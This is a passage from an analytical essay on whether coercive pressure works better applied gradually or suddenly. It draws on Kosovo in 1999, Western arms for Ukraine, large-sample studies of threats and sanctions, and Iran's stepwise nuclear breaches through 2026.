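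Unlike Johnson, the allies kept raising the pressure. Greece and Italy proposed a pause for Easter, but NATO stopped bombing only for bad weather. From 24 May it attacked the power grid for three nights with ordinary explosives and cut off electricity to 80% of Serbia. Kosovo was thus much closer than Rolling Thunder to the steadily rising campaign that defenders of gradualism describe, although NATO improvised it after its original plan failed.

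### Why Milosevic gave in

On 3 June Milosevic accepted terms that a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, had brought to Belgrade. His forces left Kosovo and NATO troops moved in. He died in 2006 while on trial in The Hague and left no reliable account of his reasons, so explanations of his decision rest mainly on what changed shortly before he agreed.

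Lambeth gives the most weight to the bombing. NATO did more damage to Yugoslavia's infrastructure in its last week than in the two months before, with almost no losses of its own, so Milosevic could expect the damage to continue as long as he resisted. By late April local economists estimated that the bombing had halved the country's output. Milosevic's business associates owned some of the bombed factories, and American officials said that senior army officers had begun to press him to settle. Stephen Hosmer, in a companion study for RAND, thought Milosevic yielded mainly because he expected far worse bombing if he refused.

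British General Michael Jackson, who led the peacekeepers into Kosovo, thought Russia's decision to support NATO's terms was the most important event in ending the war. Milosevic had hoped that Moscow would split the alliance or at least protect him from it. A UN tribunal had indicted him for crimes against humanity on 27 May, which made it harder for any government to rescue him.

Some observers instead credited the threat of a ground invasion. In May the British government pressed for an invasion, Clark was drawing up plans, and the Americans told Chernomyrdin that Clinton was seriously considering it. Lambeth replies that an invasion would have taken months to prepare, while bombs were falling every day. His reply does not quite rule out the idea, since a threat that is months away can still persuade someone who sees no chance of escaping it.

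The terms had also changed a little. The proposal Milosevic rejected in March would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia, and it called for a meeting after three years to settle Kosovo's future, taking account of the will of its people. The June agreement confined the troops to Kosovo, put the province under the United Nations and reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty. These were face-saving changes for a government losing control of the territory, but George would have expected them to help.

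The argument about pace depends on which of these reasons mattered most. If Milosevic gave in because of the damage to power stations and factories, Short has a case that NATO could have had the same result in April, and the expelled Albanians suffered because of the delay. If Hosmer is right that Milosevic feared worse bombing, NATO benefited from having left some targets standing, as Schelling would have predicted. If Russia's change of side was decisive, heavier bombing in March might have delayed it, because Moscow was furious about the bombing. These explanations are compatible, and heavier bombing from the start would probably have shortened the war if the alliance had survived it.

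The slow start did have one of the effects critics predict. Lambeth thinks the first month almost certainly convinced Milosevic that he could ride out the attack. But he eventually corrected that mistake, because NATO kept attacking and its strikes got heavier.

Apart from pace, Kosovo differed from Vietnam mainly in how much the side being bombed could achieve by adapting. Hanoi used its time to build defences that shot down almost a thousand aircraft. Milosevic's defences shot down two, because NATO had stealth aircraft, weapons it could release from a distance and good jamming equipment, and kept most of its pilots above 15,000 feet. Hiding saved much of his army but did not inflict heavy losses on NATO. Yugoslavia was also industrialised and isolated, and no great power replaced what it lost. Milosevic could give up Kosovo and hope to stay in power. Hanoi in 1965 had the support of China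 and the Soviet Union and was fighting for a goal its leaders would not give up.

### Arms for Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and its allies sent weapons and money to a country under attack by a stronger one and tried not to be drawn in. Their role was more like the one the Soviet Union and China had played in Vietnam in 1965. Supplying Ukraine is a way to deny Russia its aims while Ukrainians do the fighting. Russia, which had nuclear weapons, was the side making deterrent threats.

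President Biden decided at the outset that American forces would not fight Russian ones and that NATO would not help Ukraine strike beyond its borders. Within those limits, Washington released more powerful weapons a few at a time, usually after first refusing them.

| Weapon | At first | Change of policy | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot air defence missiles | not on offer for most of 2022 | pledged December 2022 | April 2023 |
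| Abrams tanks | not on offer in 2022 | promised January 2023 | arrived September 2023 |
| F-16 fighters | Biden said no in January 2023 | training approved May 2023 | summer 2024 |
| ATACMS missiles, with a range of up to 300 km | refused in 2022 | shorter-range version sent in autumn 2023, longer-range in spring 2024 | fired into Russia from November 2024 |

Ukrainian and Western critics object to the intervals between increases in Western aid. Solodkyy's *The Failure of 'Escalation Management'* (2024), a paper from a Kyiv think tank, argues that Western fear of Russia has deepened and lengthened the war. The Liberal Patriot's *Against Escalation Management* objects to the assumption that Washington can steer events by finely adjusting its aid. Critics made a similar objection to McNamara's targeting. Euromaidan Press wants allies to deliver what they have promised without new conditions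 and to state publicly what they will do if Russia escalates.

The critics' best evidence is that Russia adapted while the allies escalated slowly. While allied governments were deciding whether to send tanks in the winter of 2022–23, the Russian army was building deep belts of mines, trenches and obstacles across southern Ukraine, which stopped the Ukrainian offensive the following summer. After American rocket artillery destroyed many ammunition depots in the summer of 2022, Russian commanders moved their stores farther back. In September 2024 the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, argued against letting Ukraine fire ATACMS into Russia, partly because the Russians had already moved the aircraft that dropped glide bombs beyond the missiles' range, which the long delay had helped them to do.

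Pace is not the only possible explanation in Ukraine either. The United States sent 31 Abrams tanks, too few to change the war even if they had arrived sooner. Janice Gross Stein (2023), in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, points out that Ukraine was using up shells and missiles faster than Western factories could replace them, and that crews needed months of training. She accepts, however, that the refusal to send long-range missiles was a matter of deliberate restraint.

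### Testing Russia's thresholds

Stein, a Canadian political scientist, gives the fullest defence of the small steps. Nobody in Washington knew what would make President Putin widen the war, and she doubts that Putin knew either, since leaders often discover their limits only when they act. In her account the Americans relied on "learning by doing". They sent a new kind of weapon, waited to see whether Russia did more than protest, and then sent the next. By the spring of 2023 Ukraine had received or been promised many weapons that had been off limits a year before. Russia had not attacked the supply convoys in NATO countries or used nuclear weapons.

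The most dangerous moment came in the autumn of 2022, after Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv and while they were pushing the Russians back around Kherson. American intelligence overheard senior Russian officers discussing when they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, apparently without Putin. The top American and Russian generals discussed the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine. The CIA's director warned his Russian counterpart of serious consequences, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, joined Germany's chancellor in opposing any use of nuclear weapons in the war. On 27 October Putin said that Russia saw no need to use them. Stein concludes that the mix of warnings and reassurance seems to have worked, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of Russian intentions.

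Critics answer that Putin was never going to use nuclear weapons, because he would have lost the support of China and India and gained little on the battlefield. On this view, a bluff deterred the allies. Stein says nobody outside Putin's small circle can know this. She also warns against treating each step that passes quietly as proof that the next is safe. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat whom she quotes, thinks a government advancing by small steps will probably not know when it has crossed the line.

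An invented example shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose there are 20 possible steps. Western leaders see a 50% chance that Russia is bluffing about all of them and a 50% chance that one of them, equally likely to be any of the 20, would start a wider war. The first step carries a 2.5% risk. After ten steps without a wider war, the chance that Russia is bluffing has risen, as the critics say, from 50% to 67%. But the risk of the eleventh step has also risen, to about 3.3%, because any threshold must be among the ten remaining steps.

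Taking all 20 steps would carry a 50% risk, whether leaders took them at once or one by one. Small steps are safer only if leaders stop early, either because they recognise a warning and stop in time, which Washington failed to do in Korea in 1950, or because they have already achieved enough. If the threshold moves with Russia's fortunes in the war, as Stein thinks it does, leaders can learn even less from past steps about the next one.

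One Russian threat was tested more or less directly. In September 2024, while Washington was reviewing its ban on Ukraine firing longer-range missiles into Russia, Putin said that lifting it would put NATO at war with Russia. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024), this was unconvincing, and Western governments had too often let Putin define what counted as escalation. Biden lifted the ban in November, after North Korean troops had joined the Russian side, and Ukraine fired ATACMS missiles into Russia on 19 November. Putin approved a looser nuclear doctrine the same day. Two days later his forces fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but they did not attack any NATO country.

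Critics saw this as one more empty threat and argued that the months of delay had only given Russia time to move its aircraft. Defenders can reply that the ban ended after nearly three years of smaller steps, so nobody knows how Putin would have reacted to the same missiles in March 2022. The same problem arises with the bombing of North Vietnam's fuel stores and airfields, which China tolerated in 1966 and 1967 but might not have tolerated in early 1965.

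President Trump had different aims in the war in 2025 but kept some of the caution. That October he considered giving Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can reach Moscow, and decided against it. Strategists have since also begun to argue about the next limited war with a nuclear power, and about how allies willing to take different levels of risk might agree on limits before the fighting starts. The dispute over Ukraine remains unresolved in 2026 because the Russian records that might show whether Putin ever came close to widening the war are closed.

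## What comparative studies of threats, bombing and sanctions find about pace

Comparing dozens or hundreds of cases of coercion may partly average out the differences that make single wars hard to compare. But pace is almost absent from the analysis in four of the collections most relevant to the dispute.

The political scientist Matthew Cebul summarises the results of Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's 2003 edited book on American coercive diplomacy. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists demands that one state backed with a threat of force against another. *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter 2001) covers coercion by bombing, and The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes its totals. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues 2007) covers sanctions, which are cuts in trade, finance or aid that a government uses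 to change another's policy.

| Study | Cases | Years | What counted as success | Result | Was pace measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and Cronin | 15 prominent American attempts | after the Cold War | the target giving way, wholly or in part | no complete success, and more failures than qualified successes | not in the tally |
| Sechser | 210 threats | 1918–2001 | full compliance with the main demand | 87 successes (41%) | not in his comparisons |
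| Horowitz and Reiter | 53 attempts | 1917–1999 | the target meeting the attacker's demand | 19 successes (36%) | not among the hypotheses tested |
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 174 episodes, giving 204 observations | 1914–2000 | the goal at least partly met, with sanctions contributing | 34% successes | no, only how long sanctions lasted |

### Threats and bombing

Art and Cronin's 15 cases are too few to show much about pace. If half were slow and half fast, and each half contained both large and small demands, there would be about four cases of each kind. In a small set, a few disputed judgements can also change the result. In a review in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser examined a claim, based on 19 cases, that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. He disputed three of the Cold War successes, including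 the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972. When those three are not counted as successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27%.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a success. Bratton (2005), in *When Is Coercion Successful?*, notes that one scholar calls the 1991 Gulf War a failure because Iraq did not leave Kuwait until the coalition used force, while another calls it a success for bombing. Kosovo is a limited success at best if the case starts with the threats of March 1998, and a clear one if it starts with the first bomb a year later. Anyone measuring pace would also have to choose a starting point, and NATO's pressure looks much slower when counted from the threats than from the first bomb.

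Sechser's set is large enough to avoid the first problem, but his counting rules hide most of the evidence about pace. He leaves out threats between states already at war, and usually treats each new threat as a new case, so a campaign of rising threats can appear as several separate episodes. In one comparison that bears on the dispute, challengers who mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres got full compliance in 50% of cases, and those who did neither got it in 12.5%. That supports backing threats with a show of force, but the comparison doesn't distinguish manoeuvres by size or speed.

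More surprisingly, he found that challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for those that spent less. Nuclear states threatening non-nuclear ones succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* explains this by what strong states ask for.

In his model a coercer demands part of something the target owns, and if the target refuses, the two fight for all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thing is worth 100 and the coercer has a 60% chance of winning a war. Whoever wins, the coercer would lose 20 by fighting, a weak target 30 and a tough one 10. A tough target can expect 30 from fighting (40% of 100, less 10), so it will give up as much as 70. A weak one can expect only 10, so it will give up as much as 90. The coercer does not know which it faces. It can demand 70 and be sure of getting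 it, or demand 90 and risk a war. Demanding 90 is better on average if the chance of facing a tough target is below 40%. If the coercer were stronger and would lose only 10 by fighting, demanding 90 would be better up to a chance of 50%. Stronger states therefore risk war more often, and their threats fail more often, although they do better on average.

Comparisons of slow and sudden pressure can mislead if the governments that could strike hard and early also tended to ask for more, because their failures might come from the demands rather than the pace. The prospect of later demands also gives targets a reason to resist early steps. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) finds that when another demand may follow, a weak target refuses some demands that it would otherwise accept, since giving way would show that it is weak. The paper argues that challengers should allow for the damage that yielding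 does to a target's reputation, and that they can offset it with side payments or smaller demands. This argument applies mainly to demands that grow step by step. A coercer that raises the pressure while keeping its demand fixed, and can convince the target that the demand will not grow, should have less trouble.

Horowitz and Reiter tested whether the success of coercion depended on the target's military vulnerability, its civilian vulnerability, its type of government and whether the attacker demanded a change of leaders. Coercion worked more often when the target's armed forces were more exposed, and less often when the attacker wanted new leaders. Civilian vulnerability made no difference. These results support Pape's case for denial over punishment. They also suggest that critics of the air war on North Vietnam had a better case against the choice of targets than against the timetable,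 though the study did not compare the two explanations.

### The advice to impose sanctions at once

The argument about pace is most explicit in the literature on sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues headed one recommendation "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw". They wrote that political leaders like to add sanctions a little at a time, to avoid an immediate confrontation and to justify using force later. They advised governments to impose sanctions with maximum impact, which they thought would also give a better chance of avoiding military escalation. Malcolm Baldrige, President Reagan's commerce secretary, reportedly kept an earlier version of their recommendations on an index card for cabinet debates.

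They argued that slow sanctions give the target time to adapt and let public support fade, much as McCone had argued about slow bombing in 1965. They added that the target's government can rally nationalist feeling, and that foreign competitors, or the sanctioning country's own firms, undercut the measures.

They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. The government got at least part of what it wanted in 54% of cases, but sanctions contributed enough for only 34% to count as successes. The averages below are their main evidence for the hammer. The cost averages leave out Iraq, where costs were far higher than anywhere else.

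| Goal of the sanctions | Cost to target, successes (% of GNP) | Cost to target, failures (% of GNP) | Length, successes (years) | Length, failures (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 3.4 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Weakening the target's military | 2.1 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
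| Other major policy change | 5.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| All | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 8.4 |

Successful sanctions cost the target about twice as much as failed ones and lasted about half as long. The costs support heavy sanctions, except where the goal was to stop a minor military adventure. They don't show how quickly to impose sanctions, because a government could impose a cost of 3.3% of the target's GNP in a week or over several years.

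The lengths are weaker evidence than they look, because successful campaigns could be shorter even if waiting did nothing to reduce the chance of success. If every sanctions campaign had a 5% chance of succeeding in each year, and governments gave up after ten years, about 40% of campaigns would succeed, after five years on average, and every failure would last ten. That is close to the ratio in the table. Hufbauer and colleagues also accept that long sanctions attract help for the target from another major power, and that this help makes the sanctions last longer.

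An appendix to their book fits a statistical model with 15 explanatory variables to 184 observations. Higher cost to the target is associated with success in every version of the model. None of the variables measures how quickly a government imposed sanctions or how long they lasted. The analysis excludes 11 cases in which governments threatened sanctions but never imposed them.

The clearest example of sanctions imposed all at once is the embargo on Iraq. The United Nations imposed it within days of the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and almost every country took part. That December, three members of the team published an article in the Washington Post explaining why the sanctions would work. President Bush went to war in January, so nobody knows whether they would have worked in another year. The team's book counts the sanctions as a failure at freeing Kuwait, because military force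 did that. The embargo stayed in place, in some form, until 2003.

Hufbauer and colleagues concede that their advice is hard to follow when the goal is ambitious. Governments then usually need allies, and allies either take time to agree or insist on weaker measures. NATO faced the same difficulty over Kosovo.

### Later work on sanctions, and Russia

Later researchers have argued more about how often sanctions work than about how fast to impose them. The Hufbauer team said in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, that it counts results well short of total victory as successes. Researchers who also count negotiated settlements put the success rate between 40.8% and 56.3%, according to *Sanctions Effectiveness*, an online review of the field. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites studies with rates as low as 5%. Changing the definition of success alone can therefore move the rate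 by more than any plausible effect of pace.

Some recent work studies the threats made before sanctions are imposed. *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* found that threats work better the more the sanctions would cost the target. This supports threatening heavy sanctions. It also fits Schelling's advice to hold harm in reserve, since a target that gives in to the threat never feels the sanctions.

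Other writers favour broad sanctions. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, put the success rate of conventional trade and financial sanctions at about 40% and that of most targeted ones at about 20%. McMaster, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Sanctions as a Tool of Economic Statecraft*, argue for comprehensive sanctions, with humanitarian exemptions and many countries taking part. H. R. McMaster is the historian who condemned graduated pressure in Vietnam, but a government could still impose comprehensive sanctions gradually. The Enough Project's policy brief *Five Lessons from a Sanctions Practitioner* is closer to the Vietnam critics' view. It advises against imposing sanctions for symbolic reasons if officials do not mean them, and warns that targets learn to reduce their effect.

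Russia has faced both gradual and rapid sanctions. After it seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and Europe imposed limited sanctions on an economy that, according to Lawfare, was larger than those of all other countries under American sanctions combined. Over the next eight years Russia built its own payment-card system and cut its holdings of dollars. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the allies froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves within days. They moved much more slowly on oil. The European Union's ban on most seaborne Russian crude took effect only in December 2022, and by then Russia was selling far more to India and China. The United States did not impose full sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, until October 2025.

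The freeze on Russia's reserves was about as sudden as a financial sanction can be, yet the invasion went on, which counts against the critics of slow pressure. But the critics can point to the oil money that kept coming in. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5% that year, and it shrank by no more than about 2%, partly because of that money. The slow restrictions on oil therefore probably weakened the effect of the freeze. Still, Hufbauer and colleagues had found some degree of success in only 19% of cases against hostile targets, and had warned against expecting much from sanctions on large, stable autocracies. On their figures, the allies' chances were poor however quickly they acted.

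### Who gets slow pressure

The allies acted fastest where it hurt them least. Freezing the reserves hurt Russia far more than it hurt them, whereas Europe depended on Russian oil. If governments choose the pace to suit the case, comparing the success rates of slow and sudden pressure will mostly mean comparing different kinds of case, which is the selection problem.

Suppose a researcher has 200 cases. In 100 of them, the coercer cares a great deal about the outcome and succeeds half the time. In the other 100, it cares little and succeeds a fifth of the time. Pace makes no difference to the success rate in either group. Governments usually move fast when they care and slowly when they do not.

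| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer cares a great deal (50% succeed) | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Coercer cares little (20% succeed) | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All cases | 44 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

Pace has no effect, although slow pressure seems to fail far more often than fast pressure. Researchers could see this by comparing governments that cared equally, but there is no reliable record of how much each one cared.

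Selection can also make heavy pressure look less effective than it is. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* (Glick-Unterman, 2020), a Stanford honours thesis, catalogued American presidents' threats and military mobilisations since 1970 and found that, beyond some point, opponents were less likely to give in to costlier signals. Glick-Unterman suggests that presidents use their costliest signals last, when coercion is probably already failing and they are preparing for war. Suppose a small first step persuades 40 opponents out of 100, and a heavy attack then persuades 10 of the 60 who refused. Small steps succeed 40% of the time and heavy attacks 17%, even if a heavy attack at the start would have persuaded all 50.

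These two errors push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The collections are also too small to reliably detect a moderate difference. If slow pressure succeeded 35% of the time and sudden pressure 45%, a researcher would need about 375 cases of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards, even if governments chose the pace at random. None of the four collections has even 375 cases in total.

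These studies should hardly change anyone's mind about pace. They are better evidence that the demand matters. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases with modest goals and 30% of the rest, and Horowitz and Reiter's result on demands for new leaders is consistent with this. Both findings fit George's view of coercion, but governments choose their demands as well as their pace, so selection may affect these results too. A test of pace would need the date and size of every step, along with what the coercer demanded and how much each side cared.

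## When the other side breaches in small steps: salami tactics and Iran's nuclear limits

In the wars and sanctions described so far, the coercer chose between small steps and large ones. Sometimes the other side takes the small steps. A rival that has agreed to a limit may exceed it by a little, wait to see what happens, and then exceed it by a little more. This creeping breach often has a plausible innocent explanation. It is one kind of salami tactics, which means gaining by steps that are each too small to provoke a serious response. The government that wants the limit kept has to decide which breaches, if any, to answer.

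### Gaining ground without crossing a red line

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, explained salami tactics with a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, until "we are calling to him not to swim out of sight". The parents could have objected at any point, but no step was much worse than the one before.

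States can do the same because nobody can define a commitment in every detail. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered over its border. A rival can therefore try a small trespass, call it an accident if anyone objects, and treat it as a precedent if nobody does. Small violations of a truce can grow this way without the other side ever feeling bound to act. The tactic can fail if the rival misjudges how much the other side will tolerate. Schelling thought the Soviets made this mistake with Washington over Cuba, after using the tactic there for a long time.

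*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article by the political scientist Richard Maass, models this. The violator changes the situation without asking, and the defender must either accept the change or try to reverse it. If reversing it means fighting, the defender now has to take the step that risks war. In the model, the defender accepts the change when retaliating would hurt it more than the present and future losses it expects to prevent.

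Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violator could take ten slices worth 5 each, and that the defender could stop the whole process by retaliating but would lose 20 in doing so. A defender who looks only at the first slice compares 5 with 20 and does not retaliate. A defender who thinks the other nine may follow has another 45 at stake, and should retaliate if it thinks the chance of that is above one in three. The violator therefore has good reason to make every slice look like the last. But Maass also lists reasons why leaders in a long rivalry tend to overestimate each other's ambitions, so the defender could overestimate the chance of further slices as well as underestimate it.

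Dan Altman, another political scientist, treats a crisis as a contest in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015). One side looks for ways to advance without attacking, and the other tries to block them all with red lines, which are limits it threatens to punish others for crossing. He found that two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as a disputed stretch of border or an island between two countries. A red line is weak if it is arbitrary, imprecise or hard to verify, or if it leaves open another route to the same end.

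Israel drew a line of the last kind in 2012, on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to the 3–5% that most power stations use, or to about 90% for bombs. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough 20% enriched uranium for one bomb, which analysts put at roughly 250 kg. Iran stayed below that amount by converting some of the material into oxide, but it also installed thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and so got closer to being able to make a bomb quickly.

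### Counting each step or the running total

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government responds only when a rival raises some limited activity by more than 10% in one step. The rival starts at the limit and raises the activity by 5% ten times. The government never responds, yet the activity ends up 63% above the limit (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). If the government had compared each new level with the original limit, it would have responded at the second step, when the activity was 10.25% above the limit.

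A rival that knows about the running total can stop just short of 10%, so the rule limits what cheating can gain but doesn't prevent it. Governments easily lose track of the total because officials tend to compare the latest report with the previous one. A government that let the last step pass also finds it awkward to explain why the next one matters.

Small breaches are harder to count when the limited quantity also fluctuates naturally. *How to detect a salami slicer* (2020), a mathematical paper on fraud, studies a thief who takes small sums from an account whose balance moves at random. A simpler calculation shows the difficulty. If the balance typically moves by 5 units a month, the random movements partly cancel, so after *n* months they typically total about 5 × √*n*. A thief who takes 2 a month has taken 50 after 25 months, twice the typical random movement of 25, and the owner will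 probably notice. A thief who takes 1 a month reaches the same ratio only after 100 months, when he has taken 100, twice as much as the first thief.

Uranium doesn't fluctuate like this, and inspectors can weigh it. For several years after 2019, everyone concerned knew to within a few kilograms how far Iran had exceeded its uranium limit.

### Iran's steps after the 2015 agreement

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were reporting that Iran had kept to it. He then restored American sanctions, which drove most European companies out of Iran.

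Iran waited a year, then announced on 8 May 2019 that it would stop observing some of the limits. It gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links. When they did not, it took another step, and it continued to take steps roughly every 60 days until January 2020.

| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | stock of enriched uranium reaches 205 kg | 202.8 kg |
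| 8 July 2019 | enrichment to about 4.5% | 3.67% |
| September 2019 | free development of advanced centrifuges | a narrow research programme |
| November 2019 | enrichment at Fordow, a site under a mountain | none there until 2031 |
| January 2020 | no cap on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 enriching uranium |
| January 2021 | enrichment to 20% | 3.67% |
| February 2021 | an end to short-notice inspections | inspectors may ask to visit undeclared sites |
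| April 2021 | enrichment to 60% | 3.67% |

The first breach was about two kilograms, or 1% of the limit. The stock was 19% above the limit by August 2019, 84% above it by November, and twelve times the limit a year after that. Under both rules in the earlier calculation, a response would have been due by the end of August. Iran got this far without hiding its steps or keeping them below a threshold, because the other governments saw each step but had no response they were willing to use.

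The percentages in the table also understate how close the later steps brought Iran to weapons-grade uranium. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the start, because the centrifuges have to handle so much unwanted material. Uranium at 3.67% has already had more than half the enrichment work needed for a bomb, uranium at 20% about nine-tenths, and uranium at 60% nearly all of it. A running total of breaches has to measure what matters, which here was the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. That was about a year under the agreement. In July 2024 the American secretary of state put it at one or two weeks.

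### What the answers changed

| Answer | What followed |
|---|---|
| A European company for trade without dollars, 2019; a formal dispute procedure, January 2020 | one completed transaction; the stock kept growing |
| The killing of Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, November 2020 | a law ordering enrichment to 20% and fewer inspections |
| Sabotage of the enrichment plant at Natanz, April 2021 | enrichment to 60% within a week |
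| Censure by the IAEA's board, June and November 2022 | removal of 27 monitoring cameras, then 60% enrichment at Fordow too |
| An informal understanding with Washington, 2023 | slower production of 60% uranium for some months |
| Israeli and American air strikes, June 2025 | wrecked plants, and no inspections at the bombed sites |
| The return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | an end to Iran's latest agreement on inspections |

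Iran answered several of these measures with a larger step than it might otherwise have taken, which resembles the spiral that Jervis described. But not every step was caused by the event it followed. Iran announced its fifth step in January 2020, two days after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, though the step was due that week anyway. The 2023 understanding is the only response in the table that slowed enrichment without damaging anything, and it brought Iran money in return.

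*Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), written for JINSA, a Washington group that promotes military ties between the United States and Israel, argues that Iran deliberately expanded its enrichment slowly, to gain leverage and get closer to a weapon without moving fast enough to bring on painful consequences. In Noronha's account, stockpiling more uranium at levels Iran had already reached would cause only "consternation" in the West, but enriching to 90% risked an attack. This unspoken limit at 90% left Iran free to do almost everything else. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew by 20.6 kg in the three months to May 2024, to 142.1 kg, and reached 440.9 kg by June 2025. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought this was enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

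### Bargaining, adaptation or both

The steps of 2019 look mostly like bargaining. Iran announced them in advance, attached a demand and a date to each, and said it could reverse them if sanctions relief returned. A government cheating to get a bomb would have been unlikely to invite inspectors to measure the excess. Here Iran was the one escalating gradually, to put pressure on the Europeans, and the method failed for a reason George would have recognised. Iran was demanding something European governments could not deliver, because they could not make their companies risk American penalties.

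Iran adapted from the start, and did so more over time. Fordow was much harder to bomb than Natanz. Even if Iran put its advanced centrifuges into storage, its engineers would still know how to build and run them. Iran also found buyers in China for oil that others would no longer take, which weakened the American sanctions regardless of what happened to the uranium. From 2021 it let inspectors see less, which helps a government that expects an attack as much as one that is hiding a weapons programme.

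The steps were probably both, and the balance shifted towards adaptation after 2020. Domestic politics also mattered, since parliament passed the December 2020 law over the objections of President Hassan Rouhani's government. Iran's leaders may not have decided what the uranium was for. Noronha thought they saw a position just short of a bomb as their best option, whether they kept it or traded it away.

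### The strikes and the missing uranium

American and Iranian envoys began talks in April 2025, and Trump set a deadline of about 60 days. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The twelve days of fighting killed about a thousand people in Iran and around thirty in Israel.

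Iran had misjudged what its rivals would tolerate or how well it could protect itself. In August 2024, Noronha wrote that Iran would struggle to prevent a strike if Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. Israel did so that autumn, removing a deterrent that Iran's gradual escalation had partly depended on.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that Iran had been running, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). But inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily until then, and afterwards Iran kept them out of the sites that had been hit. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which gave Iran 30 days to resume full cooperation, account for the uranium and talk to Washington directly. Grossi and Iran's foreign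 minister agreed on new inspection rules in Cairo on 9 September. The sanctions still returned at the end of the month, and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement, then declared it void on 20 November.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June, but the memorandum soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). At the start of December the American navy was blockading Iranian ports. Washington wants a written promise that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium, as Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reports. Iran's security chief says the uranium will stay where it is, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 12 November Trump said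 the United States did not need a deal.

The next day the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspectors cannot locate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that printed the IAEA report in Persian, rightly stresses that being unable to verify is not proof of diversion. The IAEA report also describes regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where the agency believes Iran keeps its most enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency fears Iran is moving some of it to a nearby enrichment plant. Inspectors have never seen the plant, which they were due to visit on the day Israel attacked.

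So the heavy strikes turned a large breach that outsiders could measure into one of unknown size. Critics of gradualism can reasonably say that the strikes came six years late. In July 2019 Iran had 205 kg of low-enriched uranium and none at 60%. Defenders can reply that bombing Iran then, over a two-kilogram breach and after the United States had left the agreement, would have ended inspections when Iran was still about a year from having enough material for a weapon. Grossi has asked Iran for "gradual measures" to restore monitoring, which is close to what Osgood recommended for two suspicious rivals.

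### Iraq's obstruction, 1991–1998

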